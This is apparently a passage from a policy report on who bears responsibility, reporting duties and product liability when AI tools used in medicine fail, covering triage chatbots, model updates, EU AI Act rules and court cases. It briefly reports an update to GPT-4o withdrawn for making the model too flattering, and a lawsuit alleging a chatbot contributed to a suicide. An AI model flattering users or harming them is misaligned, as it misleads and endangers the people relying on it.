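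Each party has a plausible reason to think the duty belongs to someone else. The maker can argue that a nurse makes the final decision. The nurse can reply that the hospital bought the tool because nobody had time to read every letter, and the model company can point to terms that exclude clinical use. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that health-care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing these devices by their risk, but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

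In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter found that two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, readily gave the kind of advice the FDA regulates as a medical device, including in emergencies. Both models are now old, and the study didn't measure how often doctors follow such advice.

The risk is more direct when patients use the tool themselves. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to an emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, and a severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so this isn't a general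 error rate. The tool made no such error in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke.

The system's crisis messages were less predictable. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, a message offering help appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms, and in none when it also contained normal laboratory results. A maker that had to follow ISO 14971 would need to look for failures like this before release. But in a discussion reported in *Managing vulnerability*, participants observed that companies often sell chatbots as "wellness" tools, which keeps them outside device law even though people use them for medical problems.

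In an older case, hospitals and a software company disagreed about who should have made a tool safe. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Under the current guidance, software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a medical device.

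Device law can cover language models when a company states a medical purpose. Prof. Valmed, which uses a ChatGPT model to search medical guidelines for doctors, received European approval as a class IIb device in 2025, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. However, *Blocking the Reflection* counted it as the only system of its kind classified as a device in the EU in January 2026. How much harm the unregulated tools do is also unclear. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that several models performed well on many low-risk questions about lung conditions. None of these studies counted injured patients.

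### When does a component count as a safety component?

The triage tool is itself a medical device, but AI that is just one part of a device is high-risk under the AI Act only if it counts as a safety component. If it does, it must meet the Act's requirements on data, logs and testing.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. It no longer covers AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control. But Article 6(1b) makes an exception for AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it.

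An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, might have an AI component that estimates the remaining battery charge. The component's supplier might describe it as a convenience feature, and the pump maker might accept that description. But it would be dangerous if the estimate were wrong and the pump stopped while a nurse was moving the patient, so Article 6(1b) should make the component high-risk.

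The case is harder when the software's estimate is slightly too high for old batteries because the supplier had little data on them. The software works as designed, so the supplier could deny that it failed or malfunctioned. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs without a fault, but the AI Act doesn't specify whether poor performance is a "failure". A court would probably read the word broadly because the Act also regulates accuracy.

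No case has been documented yet. The gap is fairly small for medical devices, because the pump maker still has to consider a flat battery in its ISO 14971 file and the notified body still assesses the pump. If the companies misclassify the component, patients mainly lose the Act's extra checks on training data, event logs and discrimination.

### Tools that hospitals make for themselves

EU device law lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without involving a notified body. The hospital must have a suitable quality system, document the device, review experience with it and justify its claim that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It can't make the device on an industrial scale or pass it to another organisation.

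Such a device is high-risk under the AI Act only if one of its uses is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as emergency triage. If a hospital builds its own tool for ranking ordinary referral letters, the tool may get no outside check before the first patient depends on it.

The hospital's managers may not realise they have made a device. A doctor who writes instructions for a general chatbot may think of it as the supplier's product. The supplier may have ruled out high-risk uses, which under Article 25 also frees it from having to help. The IT department may have approved the chatbot for writing emails and never heard about the new use.

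There seems to be no documented injury from a hospital-made language-model tool, but one hospital-made algorithm failed publicly. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used an algorithm to decide which staff would receive the first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. It selected only 7 of about 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were treating COVID-19 patients. Hospital leaders initially blamed the algorithm, although their own staff had designed it. The comparison is only rough, because the algorithm used simple rules instead of a language model and ranked employees, not patients.

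Hospitals that develop their own predictive models may be more careful than average. In the survey of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues, these hospitals were more likely to test models on their own patients. Legal responsibility is also clearer for a hospital-made device than for most other tools, because the hospital is both maker and user. But no independent party is in a position to notice if the hospital tested its tool badly.

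### A model that changes after validation

If a supplier changes a language model, device law makes the device maker responsible for checking that the product built on it is still safe. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes EU and UK rules as requiring controlled, validated updates rather than ad hoc changes. But the model company may regard a change as routine maintenance, and the hospital may assume that a device is unchanged because it has the same name.

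Models can change in ways their users don't expect. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Half of the numbers were prime, so always answering "no" would have scored 50%. Critics of an earlier version of the test, which used only primes, argued that GPT-4 had changed its usual answer rather than lost an ability. Either change would matter to a device maker, because a triage tool that becomes more inclined to answer "routine" is dangerous.

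In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. The company's tests before release had looked good. This case involved a consumer chatbot, and there seems to be no public report of an unannounced update injuring a patient through a regulated device.

Monitoring patients' outcomes would reveal such a change only slowly. Suppose the triage tool normally misses 10 urgent letters a year, or 2.5 per quarter, and an update doubles this to 5 per quarter. The maker decides to investigate whenever a quarter has six or more misses. If misses occur independently, the chances of an investigation are:

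No change: 4% per quarter

Doubled misses: 38% per quarter

The maker would more likely than not miss the change in the first quarter, even if hospitals discovered every missed letter in time. A lower limit would catch more changes but also cause more false alarms.

The maker can close much of this gap by staying on one version of the model, running regular tests and negotiating for notice of changes. In the US, it can also agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. These measures work best for a maker with a good contract. A small company that can't keep the same version or get advance notice still has the full legal duty, and its safest option may be to choose another model.

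### Who has to report an incident, and when?

Incident reports are supposed to reveal problems that earlier checks missed. The rules have different triggers, because each authority wants to know about the harms in its own field:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device law | A device problem that led, or might have led, to death, serious harm to health or a serious public health threat | Manufacturer to device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious harm; 2 for a public health threat |
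| AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider to market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Model company to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
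| EU vehicle law | A vehicle that presents a serious risk | Carmaker to approval and market surveillance authorities | Immediately |
| DORA, for EU finance | A major technology incident, judged by criteria such as clients affected, downtime and losses | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after learning of it; later reports follow |
| US medical device rules | A device that may have contributed to death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to do so if it recurs | Manufacturer to the FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
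| US order on automated driving, as amended in 2025 | Serious crashes involving automated driving or some driver assistance | Company to the road safety agency | 5 days |

Article 73 of the AI Act avoids some duplicate reports. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law already covers injuries. It doesn't apply to cars at all, so if a drowsiness camera keeps giving false warnings to drivers from one ethnic group but causes no accidents, the carmaker probably doesn't have to report the problem to anyone.

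A company can file a false report even when its duty to report is clear. In October 2023, a robotaxi from the American company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had already struck, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's reports to the road safety agency left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Everyone knew that Cruise had to report, so the failure wasn't caused by a gap between the rules.

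### One missed referral, from the letter to the reports

Information could travel slowly. Suppose a cloud company starts serving a slightly altered model under the same version label on 1 March 2029. On 10 March, the triage tool marks a letter about back pain and weight loss as "routine". A specialist sees the patient in August and finds advanced cancer.

In September, the hospital reviews the case and notices the tool's ranking. The AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, so the hospital tells the device maker on 20 September. Under device law, the maker has until 5 October to report serious harm, or 30 September if the patient has died or the maker had not anticipated such harm. The device authority could therefore first hear of the failure almost seven months after it happened, even if everyone meets their deadlines.

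Suppose the maker then examines more letters and finds that the altered model ranks patients from one ethnic minority lower. This could breach EU equality law and require a second report under Article 73, possibly to a different authority. The 15 days under Article 73 can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, whereas the deadline under device law runs from when the manufacturer does. If the hospital discovered the unequal ranking first and waited a week to tell the maker, the maker could have only eight days left to file the Article 73 report.

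Whether the model company learns of the failure depends mostly on the device maker. Neither device law nor Article 73 requires the maker to tell its suppliers. The maker has good reason to tell them because it needs help finding the cause, but it may also fear admitting a fault or disclosing patients' data. Its complaint goes through the cloud company, which may pass it on as an ordinary support request.

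The model company must report a serious incident to the AI Office if it learns that its model was involved and the model has systemic risk. The Code of Practice also encourages it to make reporting easier for companies that build on its models. If the model company doesn't report, the AI Office might still hear about the unequal ranking, because national authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents under the Act. The missed cancer would be reported through the device authorities.

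Under the amended Act's new Article 75, a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports serious incidents to the AI Office. This rule does not cover systems related to products in Annex I, so a national authority would receive the report about the triage tool even if the model company had made the whole tool.

Scattered reports could hide a common cause. Suppose 30 medical products use the same model, and one of its faults seriously injures one patient per product every two years. Each maker would see a single, apparently isolated case in that time. Someone who could see all the reports would find:

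30 × 0.5 = 15 injuries a year

This example is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that incident databases handle AI poorly. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined US reports about roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the devices' safety. A hospital or device maker may record a late diagnosis without knowing that a model contributed to it. If the triage tool fell outside US device law, its maker wouldn't have to file a report with the FDA.

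As a partial remedy, the FDA has proposed letting model companies voluntarily give it information about their models in confidential files, according to Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026). This would help the FDA recognise when several devices depend on the same model. But filing information about how it built a model wouldn't by itself ensure that a company learns when a patient is injured.

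### Who took the blame in real disputes?

Courts and prosecutors have mostly divided blame between the company that sells or operates a system and the person using it. In 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had installed its own driving system in a Volvo and switched off Volvo's emergency braking while that system was driving. Accident investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

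In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman. Tesla argued that the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, was solely responsible. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

Neither case involved a separate company's general-purpose model. A lawsuit over the chatbot service Character.AI came closer. A mother sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide, and also sued Google as the maker of a component. In May 2025, a federal judge let the claims against both companies proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether a model's maker is liable for what another company builds with it.

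Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records. In 2024, it reached a settlement with Texas over allegedly misleading claims about the product's accuracy, but denied wrongdoing. The case concerned what the company told hospitals, not an injury to a patient, and the settlement didn't address who should have tested any underlying model.

### Can product liability fill the gaps?

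The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

This could help the patient whose letter the triage tool misread. The patient could sue the device maker, and also the model company if its model was a defective component that made the tool defective. A court could order the companies to disclose evidence. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology made proof excessively difficult and the patient had shown that the claim was likely true. The companies can't use their contract with each other to avoid liability to the patient.

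The directive also discourages careless updates. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if the defect came from software updates within its control. If the device maker agreed to let the supplier change the model, it would have trouble arguing that the change was beyond its control.

The model company could still argue in its defence that an occasional wrong answer doesn't make a general-purpose model defective. It could also blame the device maker's instructions to the model, because a component's maker isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The device maker could try to recover its costs from the model company, but their contract may limit how much it can claim.

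A hospital that only uses the triage tool isn't its manufacturer, so a claim that its nurses relied on the tool too much would fall under national negligence or medical liability law. The directive counts organisations that make products for their own use as manufacturers, but it covers only products supplied or used in a commercial activity. Whether that includes a tool a public hospital makes for its own patients may be open to dispute.

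The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. Discrimination by itself doesn't count, so patients who wait six days longer because of their ethnicity but suffer no injury can't use it. A loan applicant whom a credit model wrongly rejects can't use it either. Both would have to rely on equality or data protection law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including some about discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.
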